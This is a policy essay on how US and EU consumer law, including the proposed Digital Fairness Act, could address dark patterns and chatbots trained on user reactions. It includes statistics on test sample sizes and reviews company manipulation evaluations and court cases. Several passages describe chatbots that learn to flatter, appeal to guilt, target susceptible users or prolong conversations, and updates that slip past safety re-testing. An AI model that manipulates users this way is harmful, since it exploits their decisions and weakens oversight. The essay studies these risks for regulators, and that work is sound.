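Many dark patterns work by making a service hard to leave. Suppose a music service lets customers subscribe on one page but makes them click through six to cancel. Customers can see all six pages, and a notice about them would not make cancelling easier. Regulators in the United States and the European Union can act against such a design because of its effect on customers, even if no rule mentions cancellation pages.

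### Injury under American law

The FTC's governing law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. Deception requires a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer. Unfairness can cover the six pages even if every word on them is true. To prove it, the FTC has to establish three things:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
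3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The injury is usually financial, and it can consist of small losses to many people. If the six pages lead 200,000 customers to pay $10 for one more month, together they lose $2 million. The test can therefore cover harm that is small for each person, unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation. But the FTC does not ordinarily count distress or annoyance as substantial injury, so a chatbot that only wastes its users' time would be a harder case than one that costs them money.

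Most disputes about design arise over the second condition. The music service would argue that anyone who keeps clicking can cancel. The FTC could reply that customers had no reason to expect six pages when they subscribed, and that many who began to cancel gave up. The company's records would show how many people opened the first page and how many reached the last.

For the third condition, the FTC compares the design with a simpler one. One confirmation page prevents accidental cancellations, and a discount offer might save some customers money. Those benefits could justify one or two pages, but they hardly justify six.

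This test does not require the FTC to prove intent, although in 1981 an FTC lawyer expected to need evidence of intent in a case about subliminal advertising. If the music service had let software set the number of pages based on data about customers' clicks, the FTC would still have to prove the same three things.

### Distortion under European law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 concerns the customer's decision rather than injury. It covers almost everything businesses do to sell to consumers, before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net".

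A regulator applying the directive can first check whether a practice is on a list of those that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. If it is not on the list, the regulator considers whether it is misleading, because information is false or missing, or aggressive, because it involves harassment, coercion or undue influence. A misleading or aggressive practice is unlawful if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

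A general clause covers the remaining practices. The regulator has to show that a practice falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a business, and that it materially distorts customers' behavior or is likely to. For the six-page cancellation process, the regulator could point to competitors that let people cancel on one page, then argue that the average customer who wants to leave would probably give up and keep paying.

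This test is easier to meet than the American one in some cases, because the regulator does not have to add up customers' losses or weigh them against benefits. Regulators normally consider how a practice affects the average consumer. They can consider a vulnerable group instead, but the directive defines vulnerability by mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, which may not cover someone who is briefly lonely or exhausted.

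### Measuring what a design does

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran the kind of experiments an effects-based standard calls for. They surveyed American adults online about privacy, then told them they had been enrolled in a data-protection plan that would charge a fee after a free period. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a preselected option to accept. A third saw aggressive ones, which made people who tried to decline go through several more screens.

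The mild patterns led considerably more people to accept the plan than the neutral page did, and the aggressive patterns led more still. The researchers assigned the designs at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this result. Raising the plan's price did not noticeably weaken the effect.

Participants with less formal education were especially susceptible to the mild patterns, which a test based on the average consumer could miss.

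Unlike the mild patterns, the aggressive ones also made people angry. A company that wants repeat customers therefore has a reason to choose mild patterns, which draw fewer complaints. De Freitas and colleagues found a similar difference between the plea and the "one more thing" hook.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well. People notice obstruction when they run into it, but they may never realise that they missed a hidden term or misread a question. Dark patterns can therefore produce implicit responses, though many do not.

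### The cases against Epic Games and Amazon

The FTC used its general power over unfair practices against Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*. The agency alleged that players could buy items by accident with one button press, for example while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Epic settled and agreed to pay refunds.

Internal evidence was important in this case. According to the FTC, Epic ignored complaints from players and concerns from its own employees, and used internal tests to make the options for cancelling and getting refunds harder to find. Such tests help a regulator because they compare two designs on real customers, which would otherwise be expensive, and because they show that the company knew the result.

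The unfairness case against Epic did not need a statute on confusing buttons, because people who pay for something they did not agree to buy have plainly lost money. But the civil penalty came from a separate case, which Epic settled under the American law on children's online privacy, so the total Epic paid is a poor measure of what the unfairness test can achieve by itself.

The case against Amazon relied more on specific legislation. The FTC alleged that the company had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership programme, without their informed consent and had made cancelling needlessly difficult. It cited internal documents to argue that managers knew about the unwanted enrolments and had resisted changes that would have reduced them. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

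The FTC again alleged unfairness, but it also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. The Act requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement by collecting billing details too early. The judge could decide this from the order of events on a screen, without measuring how the screen affected customers. Amazon settled soon after the trial began and agreed to pay refunds and a civil penalty.

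The subscription statute also gave the FTC more financial power, because a violation can lead to both refunds and civil penalties. A company's first violation of the general ban on unfair practices does not normally carry a civil penalty. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court also held that the provision the agency had long used to recover customers' money in federal court did not allow it to do so.

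Both companies settled, so neither case produced a final judgment on when an interface is unfair. The cases show that the FTC can win large concessions over dark patterns when customers have lost money and the company has kept records of its choices. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same when a design takes only people's time or attention.

### The gaps in the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

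The article covers only platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store their users' content and distribute it to the public. It probably doesn't cover the music service that sells its own subscriptions, or a companion app that only sends private replies.

Even for platforms, Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already covers. A marketplace's false countdown clock falls under the directive, and a misleading request for consent to tracking falls under the GDPR. Since the directive covers most of what companies do to sell things, it is hard to say what Article 25 still covers. One example might be a menu that hides the option to report illegal content.

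These exclusions do not make the other dark patterns lawful, and national courts and regulators have acted against some of them under the directive. The gap is partly a lack of clarity, because a regulator must work out which law applies before it can judge the design.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the directive and move most of its content into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and either could seek changes. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of experts' comments, cite a timetable under which the Act would apply in full by 2030.

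Article 10 would forbid businesses from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the new rule would apply to any business with an online interface. So it would cover the music service as well as a marketplace. Where the two laws overlap, the Digital Services Act would take precedence.

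The proposed rule is also broader than the AI Act's ban on manipulation in some respects. The passage the blog quotes from Article 10 includes neither "purposefully" nor "significant harm". It covers interfaces that a company operates as well as those it designs, which may matter when a model rather than a designer produced the manipulative part.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that EU consumer law protects. The paper regards this as a clarification of how to interpret existing law. A regulator could therefore argue that a companion chatbot that reproaches users for leaving distorts a transactional decision, even if they buy nothing.

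Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission expects its proposal to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. This forecast, from the Commission's impact assessment, covers the whole proposal, not just Article 10.

Whether Article 10 would cover what a chatbot writes is less certain. A cancellation button is clearly part of an interface, but a sentence the model writes for one user might count either as part of the interface or as a message the interface delivers. If a court took the second view, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices could still apply, because the proposal keeps them.

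The proposal would also let the Commission investigate widespread violations itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, these powers are a major reason for replacing the directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. When national authorities bring cases under the EU's system of cooperation, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

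### Ten patterns and a power to add more

Alongside the general ban, the proposal blacklists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) counted ten in the leaked draft, and Domínguez de Olazábal gives the same number for the published version. Her examples include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also lists false claims of low stock and pre-ticked add-ons.

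An inspector could check for several of these dark patterns without studying customers. They could look at a shop's stock records to see whether only five items are left, and at its order page to see whether a box is already ticked. Deciding whether a design is "deliberately complicated" requires more judgement, because even an honest company may need a second page to confirm a refusal.

The ban on repeated attempts could apply to a chatbot that twice asks a departing user to stay, regardless of how it came to do so. That would depend on the final definition, which lawmakers may write with pop-up windows in mind.

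Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add patterns to the blacklist or modify them through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted by the legislature. Parliament and the Council can normally object to such an act, but they do not have to pass a new law. The current directive does not give the Commission this power, so only the legislature can change its list.

Delegated acts would make it easier to keep up with new tactics. One could take less time than even the AI Act's ban on sexual imagery did, but the Commission would still need to notice a tactic, gather evidence and define it.

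| Rule | Whom it covers | What a regulator has to prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC unfairness test | Most American businesses | Substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and benefits do not outweigh | In force |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general clause | Businesses that sell to EU consumers | Lack of professional diligence, and actual or likely material distortion | In force |
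| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, with large exclusions | Deception, manipulation or impaired choice | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 general ban | Any business with an online interface for EU consumers | Likely deception, manipulation or other material distortion | Proposed |
| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist | The same businesses | That the interface contains a listed pattern | Proposed |

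### From repeated cases to lists

Existing consumer law often already prohibited dark patterns when the Commission proposed the blacklist, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi). She writes that they spread anyway, and blames the complex assessments that regulators must make to establish unfairness. The Commission's own review of consumer law was more favourable. It concluded that general principles had served a varied market well, but also found gaps and legal uncertainty.

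Both views are compatible with a simple explanation for why effects-based standards tend to become lists of banned practices. The first time a regulator encounters a false low-stock warning, it has to explain why the warning distorts decisions. By the tenth case, it is mostly repeating itself. With a list, the regulator avoids that repetition, and companies can see in advance what they may not do.

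The American subscription statute followed a similar course. Congress passed it after an investigation into companies that had enrolled online shoppers in membership clubs without their knowledge. The FTC could already challenge such practices as unfair or deceptive, but the statute imposed specific duties to address some of the recurring problems.

But a law can include a list from the start. The EU's directive has combined a list with general tests since 2005, and the Digital Fairness Act would keep both. The general ban can catch new designs if regulators have time to bring cases about them, while the list lets regulators deal with familiar designs with less work.

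A tactic also has to recur in a recognisable form before anyone can list it. False low-stock warnings look much the same from shop to shop, but a trained chatbot can apply the same pressure differently to each user, so a regulator may take longer to recognise it as one practice.

EDRi (2026) had asked for a ban on "emotionally manipulative framing designed to pressure or distort decision-making", which would naturally describe the reproachful goodbye. To apply the ban, a regulator would have to decide what counts as manipulative and whether the framing was designed to distort a decision. Putting the practice on a list would therefore not create a bright-line ban, because the list was supposed to avoid such judgements. EDRi also wanted companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests, which would give regulators evidence like the internal records in the Epic and Amazon cases.

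### Objections to the proposal

The technology industry's main complaint is duplication. In a statement included in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argues that the EU should first consistently enforce its existing laws. It warns that several authorities could supervise similar practices under different laws. Busch, a law professor, disagrees in *Digitalregeln*, where his first impression was that the new rules fit well into existing law and close gaps in it. The complaint still has some merit, since Domínguez de Olazábal, who supports the blacklist, also wants lawmakers to clarify how Article 10 relates to the Digital Services Act.

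The CCIA also argues that the ban on repeated prompts could prohibit reminders to turn on extra login security or check a warning. This is a fair objection to a rule based on the number of requests, regardless of their purpose. An exception for security messages would be easy to write, but a broader one for users' welfare would be riskier, because a companion chatbot could present almost any plea to stay as concern for the user.

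Another dispute is over who counts as vulnerable. The proposal would extend the term to consumers facing any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair their judgement, which might include severe loneliness. The CCIA fears that companies would have to monitor users to find out who is vulnerable. Under the articles on personalised advertising and pricing, companies need not process extra data for this purpose, but the concern is reasonable for a chatbot, which may learn that a user is lonely just by talking to them. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament, questions the distinction itself, saying that most people can be cheated online and that everyone is at risk (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

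Some supporters of the blacklist think it does not go far enough. Domínguez de Olazábal asks why the Commission would ban some manipulative designs outright but largely leave adults to switch off addictive features themselves. DSA Observatory researchers had called for the list to include addictive design and for a stricter standard of "digital professional diligence", under which exploiting people's vulnerability online would itself be a violation.

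The power to extend the list is also contested. Sibony and colleagues welcome it but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital interfaces. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a legal argument about whether the power goes too far, because the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. A new outright ban could count as an essential element, especially if it stopped an entire industry from using a profitable practice.

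In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) criticises much of the proposal as too soft but calls Article 10 ambitious. He thinks its value will depend on whether authorities can enforce it effectively. Enforcement against the listed patterns largely requires staff and a willingness to inspect, but for any other design a regulator will still need evidence of how it is likely to affect people's decisions.

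## Whether effects can be proved for a trained model

Suppose that 10% of the people who use a shopping chatbot buy something. The company trains the chatbot on users' reactions, and the share rises to 10.5%. Nobody wrote a new sales tactic, and the replies look much like the old ones. A regulator who suspects manipulation would have to establish up to four things:

1. How people would have behaved with a different chatbot, or with none.
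2. That the chatbot changed some people's decisions.
3. That those decisions harmed them.
4. That the trained behaviour, and not something else such as a holiday sale, caused the change and the harm.

American unfairness law requires some version of all four, while EU consumer law is satisfied if a practice is likely to distort decisions.

Experiments can establish a comparison and a changed decision, but they rarely establish harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants, so their study measured small sacrifices, such as giving up part of a bonus to try a food supplement that did not exist. A regulator would have to find evidence of harm elsewhere, for example in refund requests or medical records.

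### Choosing a comparison

Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't measures everything the chatbot does, including its useful effects. A chatbot that explains products clearly, for example, will also sell more of them. The comparison therefore cannot show whether an effect comes from helping users, as when a tutoring chatbot explains fractions well, or from making them feel guilty, as a companion chatbot might.

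Comparing a model with an earlier version isolates the effect of an update, which would suit a case like GPT-4o's flattery. But if the earlier version was already manipulative, an equally manipulative successor will pass this test.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a tactic by comparing answers that use it with neutral ones, as De Freitas and colleagues did with neutral goodbyes. However, somebody has to decide what is neutral. If a user asks about a risky business plan, a neutral answer could be a list of pros and cons, a frank warning or a refusal to judge.

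To test for trained persuasion, it would be most informative to compare the model with a version trained without the human reactions in question. Only the company can build that version.

The choice of comparison can decide the outcome. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study with 610 British participants. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards with common arguments. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did, but the two models did not differ significantly. A critic could cite the comparison with the cards as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is manipulative, while Google could cite the comparison with the older model as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro added no new risk.

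Even two sets of cards can give very different results. The table, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' data, shows the share of participants whose existing preference became much stronger.

| What participants used | Choosing an investment | Choosing a health supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Cards that favoured one option | 17% | 58% |
| A chatbot told to promote one option | 42% | 50% |
| A chatbot also told to use manipulative tactics | 49% | 59% |

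The manipulative chatbot strengthened more people's preferences about supplements than about investments. Yet its measured effect relative to the information cards was large for investments and close to zero for supplements, because the supplement cards worked almost as well as the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found those cards more convincing because the study presented them as reviews from focus groups. All the cards were one-sided, so the study measured what a chatbot adds to biased reading material. A comparison with balanced information might have produced larger effects.

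### The number of people a test needs

In the shopping example, a company could randomly give one group of users the old chatbot and another group the new one. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who buy something in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the chatbots do not differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.105, the formula gives about 57,700 people per group, or 115,400 in total. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple these numbers.

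A rise of half a percentage point is hard to detect but can affect many people. If a chatbot has 100 million users and each makes one decision, the rise changes 500,000 decisions.

Existing studies are far too small to detect such an effect. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiment, 9.7% of the people who read cards gave up some of their bonus to try a supplement, compared with 11.0% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot. This gap is more than twice as large as the one in the shopping example, but with about 1,050 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. Google's comparison of its two models is also too small. A total of 421 people talked to a chatbot. Even if that many had used each model, the study could have reliably detected only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more in an outcome that half of people show.

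The provider of the shopping chatbot can easily run a large enough test. It needs little more than 0.1% of its users, it can decide which version each of them gets, and it already records what they buy. An outsider would have to recruit 115,400 people, which at $5 each would cost $577,000, and would need access to the old version, which the provider may have withdrawn. Comparing sales before and after the update would be cheaper, but it could not rule out the holiday sale as the cause of any change.

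Outsiders can't easily observe ordinary use either. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, explains that researchers can study a social media feed by collecting what it recommends, but only the user and the provider see a chatbot conversation. So researchers often have to ask users to donate their chats, and the people who agree may not be typical. Belli also warns that companies can withdraw access they granted voluntarily. Facebook, for instance, suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

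Even a perfect test would not help most individual customers. If the training put nobody off, 10 million of the 10.5 million people who buy something from the new chatbot would have bought something anyway, so the chance that the training caused any particular purchase is less than 5%. A court that asked whether the training had more likely than not caused one customer's purchase would have to answer no every time, and would be wrong in 500,000 cases. On these statistics alone, a customer could win only if the training had more than doubled the rate of purchases. A regulator acting for all users does not have to identify which of them the chatbot influenced.

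### Small groups, slow effects and frequent updates

The rise to 10.5% could also come entirely from a few vulnerable people. If the purchase rate rose from 10% to 35% among 2% of users and stayed at 10% among the rest, the average would still be 10.5%. A test that compared only vulnerable users would need about 40 people in each group instead of 57,700. An outsider with a questionnaire that reliably identified vulnerable users could find 80 of them by screening about 4,000 people.

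But the outsider may not know which weakness to screen for. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to recognise susceptible users from what they wrote, without anyone naming the trait it was using. If a researcher runs independent tests on 20 traits, none of which matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Any suspicious result therefore needs a second test on new people.

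Test results can also depend on where the participants live. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States showed significant differences in how people responded. A test on British participants may therefore miss an effect on Indian users, or find one that does not occur in India.

Slow influence is harder to measure. Akbulut and colleagues recorded people's decisions right after a short conversation, whereas emotional dependence on a companion may take months to develop. A company can keep a group of users on an older version for that long, but some of them will leave. If the new version is better at keeping lonely users, its remaining users will be lonelier on average even if it has made nobody lonelier. The usual remedy is to compare everyone originally assigned to each version, including those who left. But the company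 has no record of how those who left are doing unless it contacts them.

Frequent updates can also hide a change if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the company updates its model ten times, and each update raises the share of people who buy by 0.1 percentage points, taking it from 10% to 11% overall. Detecting the first increase would take about 1.4 million people in each group, but comparing the final model with the original would take only about 14,700. Keeping an old version as a fixed reference therefore makes the total change much easier to detect.

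A company may also release an update without testing it for manipulation. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if their capabilities have grown meaningfully and the growth could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To judge this, Google looks at factors such as a model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its safety tests. An update that made a chatbot more flattering but not more capable might not trigger a full assessment.

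### Manipulation tests by AI companies

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess the model again.

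The code thus makes the company that holds the data responsible for looking for the problem. But companies and regulators are still working out how. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the code's signatories met the European Commission to discuss, among other things, how to identify scenarios where manipulation could occur.

Some companies also cover manipulation in their safety policies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, compares several companies' policies. Google's includes harmful manipulation, while Amazon's focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

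Google would require extra safeguards for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this threshold exploratory and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

This threshold is poorly suited to trained persuasion. Google classifies manipulation as a form of misuse, so the policy mainly covers people who deliberately use a model to manipulate others. The shopping chatbot's company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone, and half a million unwanted purchases would probably not count as severe harm. The chatbot in Google's experiment on people was also instructed to persuade, whereas a model trained to persuade can do so without instructions.

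In another, more relevant test, Google had models talk to simulated users and counted how often the models used manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that this made the newer model more effective at manipulating people, but its experiment could have missed a modest increase. The result also does not establish that training on human reactions caused the more frequent use of these tactics, because the two models differ in many other ways.

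Counting tactics is easy enough to do after every update. In a similar test by Akbulut and colleagues, 1.9% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was given no persuasive goal, 22.3% when it was given one, and 64.5% when it was also told to manipulate. But such counts are a poor substitute for measuring people's decisions. When the same researchers studied conversations with real people, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in participants' beliefs and behaviour.

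### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way. The law's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million.

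The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it can answer people directly as well as search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Act's additional duties. It must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers, according to Hajdari. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

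These duties do not depend on proof that ChatGPT has harmed a particular person. OpenAI must look for risks before anyone sues, and the Commission can investigate how the service works. The Commission has already used the law against persuasive design. It told TikTok to change features it considered addictive or face heavy fines (AFP, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026).

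Access to data could help researchers with the comparison problem, especially if it includes the results of experiments OpenAI has already run. Conversation logs would be less useful, because people who use ChatGPT heavily may differ from others in ways the logs do not record. A right to data also does not let researchers assign users to an older model.

The designation has other limits. Article 25 of the Act bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms, and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. It is also unclear how far the new duties extend to an intimate conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web. The Commission's description covers the whole service, but OpenAI could argue that such a chat has nothing to do with search. A companion app with fewer than 45 million users in the EU falls outside these duties, even if its users are far more dependent on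 it.

### How courts treat design and cause

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on a chatbot and contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case.

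The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. If higher courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, American regulators will find it harder to restrict particular replies. The best argument for protection is that users read words and ideas, whoever or whatever produced them. The argument against it is that no person decided to say them. The lack of a human author makes it hard for regulators to prove intent behind trained persuasion, but it also helps them by weakening the company's claim to be speaking.

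A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its speech. A social media company can remove endless scrolling without changing any posts, but a companion chatbot's guilt-laden goodbye consists entirely of words. A plaintiff could still challenge the company's decision to train the chatbot on conversation length, which is a design choice.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, one day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury awarded $6 million to the user, a woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' services as a child. In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as holding the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive.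 Both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

The Los Angeles verdict shows that a plaintiff can persuade a jury about cause without an experiment on thousands of people. California law generally asks whether a company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which allows for other causes. A jury can consider one person's history in detail, while the figure of less than 5% in the shopping example is based only on averages. But juries can disagree about similar evidence and may mistake a coincidence for a cause. In the Judas Priest case, a judge who examined the research on subliminal messages rejected the families' account of the cause.

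One verdict does not bind other juries, and an appeals court could still reverse it. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns against celebrating the verdicts without considering their implications. One reason is that a feed's design does little harm unless the posts hold people's attention, so liability for design can pressure companies to restrict lawful speech.

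An American state can partly avoid the problem of proving that a chatbot caused harm by suing the company for misleading the public about safety. The state can compare what the company said about its chatbot with what the company knew, and many consumer protection laws let it seek penalties without proving that the statements injured a particular user. The company's own tests are important evidence in such a case, because its assurances may have been false if the tests revealed a danger, or unfounded if it ran no tests.

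## Rules on what a model may be trained to maximise

A regulator who cannot prove how the shopping chatbot affected customers may still be able to find out what the company trained it to increase. France's limit on brain imaging suggests a rule on this training signal, because regulators can apply the limit without judging a commercial or counting its sales. Unlike that limit, a rule on the training signal could also protect people whose reactions nobody measured, such as users of the finished model who never rated an answer.

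### Why regulate the training signal

The case for such a rule has three premises:

1. The training signal selects the techniques that a model learns.
2. The provider knows which signal it used.
3. An inspector can check it.

If all three are true, a legislature can restrict techniques that nobody has thought of yet, without waiting for evidence of their effects. For example, if a law bans only guilt appeals, the developer of a companion app can still reward its chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot may learn to appeal to users' curiosity instead. A ban on training the chatbot to prolong conversations would remove the reward for both techniques.

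The premise about selection is largely right, but companies can also select outside training, by choosing between finished models or between several possible replies. A company could stop training on engagement and get much the same result through these choices, unless the rule covered them too.

A provider that trains its own model knows what score the model is trained to maximise, because its software has to calculate that score, but it may not know what people were reacting to. A provider that builds its app on another company's model knows less. A developer can also train a model to imitate another model's answers. If the original learned from users' ratings to flatter, the imitation may flatter too, even though its developer never collected any ratings.

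An inspector could start by reading the code that calculates the score and checking the weight the company gave to each part. If the company uses a reward model, the inspector could then test it without involving any users. Suppose the inspector writes 200 pairs of replies to a user saying goodbye, with the two replies in each pair identical except that one adds a guilt appeal. If guilt had no effect on the score, the reply with the guilt appeal would score higher in about 100 pairs. If it scores higher in 150, training will tend to produce more guilt appeals. Detecting the shopping chatbot's effect on sales, by contrast, would take 115,400 people.

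This kind of inspection works only if companies are required to keep records, and it is harder when a company trains directly on clicks or choices, without a reward model.

### Off switches in the Digital Fairness Act

Two recent EU proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the EU KIDS Act, come close to regulating what companies maximise. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

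Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward people for returning, and certain interactions with AI. According to Stanciuc, the article covers both features designed to have this effect and features whose effect a company could reasonably foresee. A company therefore could not defend a chatbot's behaviour just by proving that nobody had designed it.

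The main duty is to give users an off switch. This works for autoplay, which a company can disable without changing the rest of the service. A chatbot that has learned to prolong conversations has no separate component for guilt or flattery that the company could switch off. The company could instruct the chatbot not to pressure users to stay, or offer a second model trained without the engagement signal, but users who have not noticed a tactic have little reason to look for a switch.

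The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone. It rejected this option partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The default matters if most people never change their settings. If only 5% do, a feature reaches at least 95% of users when it is on by default and at most 5% when it is off.

Campaigners had asked for the stricter version. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) calls for an off-by-default setting for features that encourage people to spend time or money. In a 2023 resolution, the European Parliament had also called for companies to turn off attention-seeking features, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in.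 This figure is weak evidence of wider public opinion, because it leaves out respondents who opposed action, and people choose whether to answer a consultation.

Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will become as tiresome as cookie banners, and that companies will use them to defend designs that the general ban on manipulation might already prohibit. The Act has some protection against evasion. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 29 forbids conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital rules, and that the Commission could update Article 17 through delegated acts.

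One idea in the consultation came closer to regulating what a model is trained to maximise. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission asked about letting consumers choose the criteria for the recommendations they receive. A video site might let users choose between videos people tend to finish and videos they later describe as worth their time. A chatbot company could offer a similar choice by training a model for each criterion, or by scoring several possible replies on the criterion the user chose.

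The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe any engaging medium, from books to television, and that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. This is a fair criticism of Article 17, which depends on those words. It applies less to a rule on the training signal, because an inspector can establish that a company trained on minutes of use without deciding whether anyone is addicted. Lawmakers would still have to say which products the rule covers, since broadcasters also use audience figures to decide what to make.

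### The EU KIDS Act

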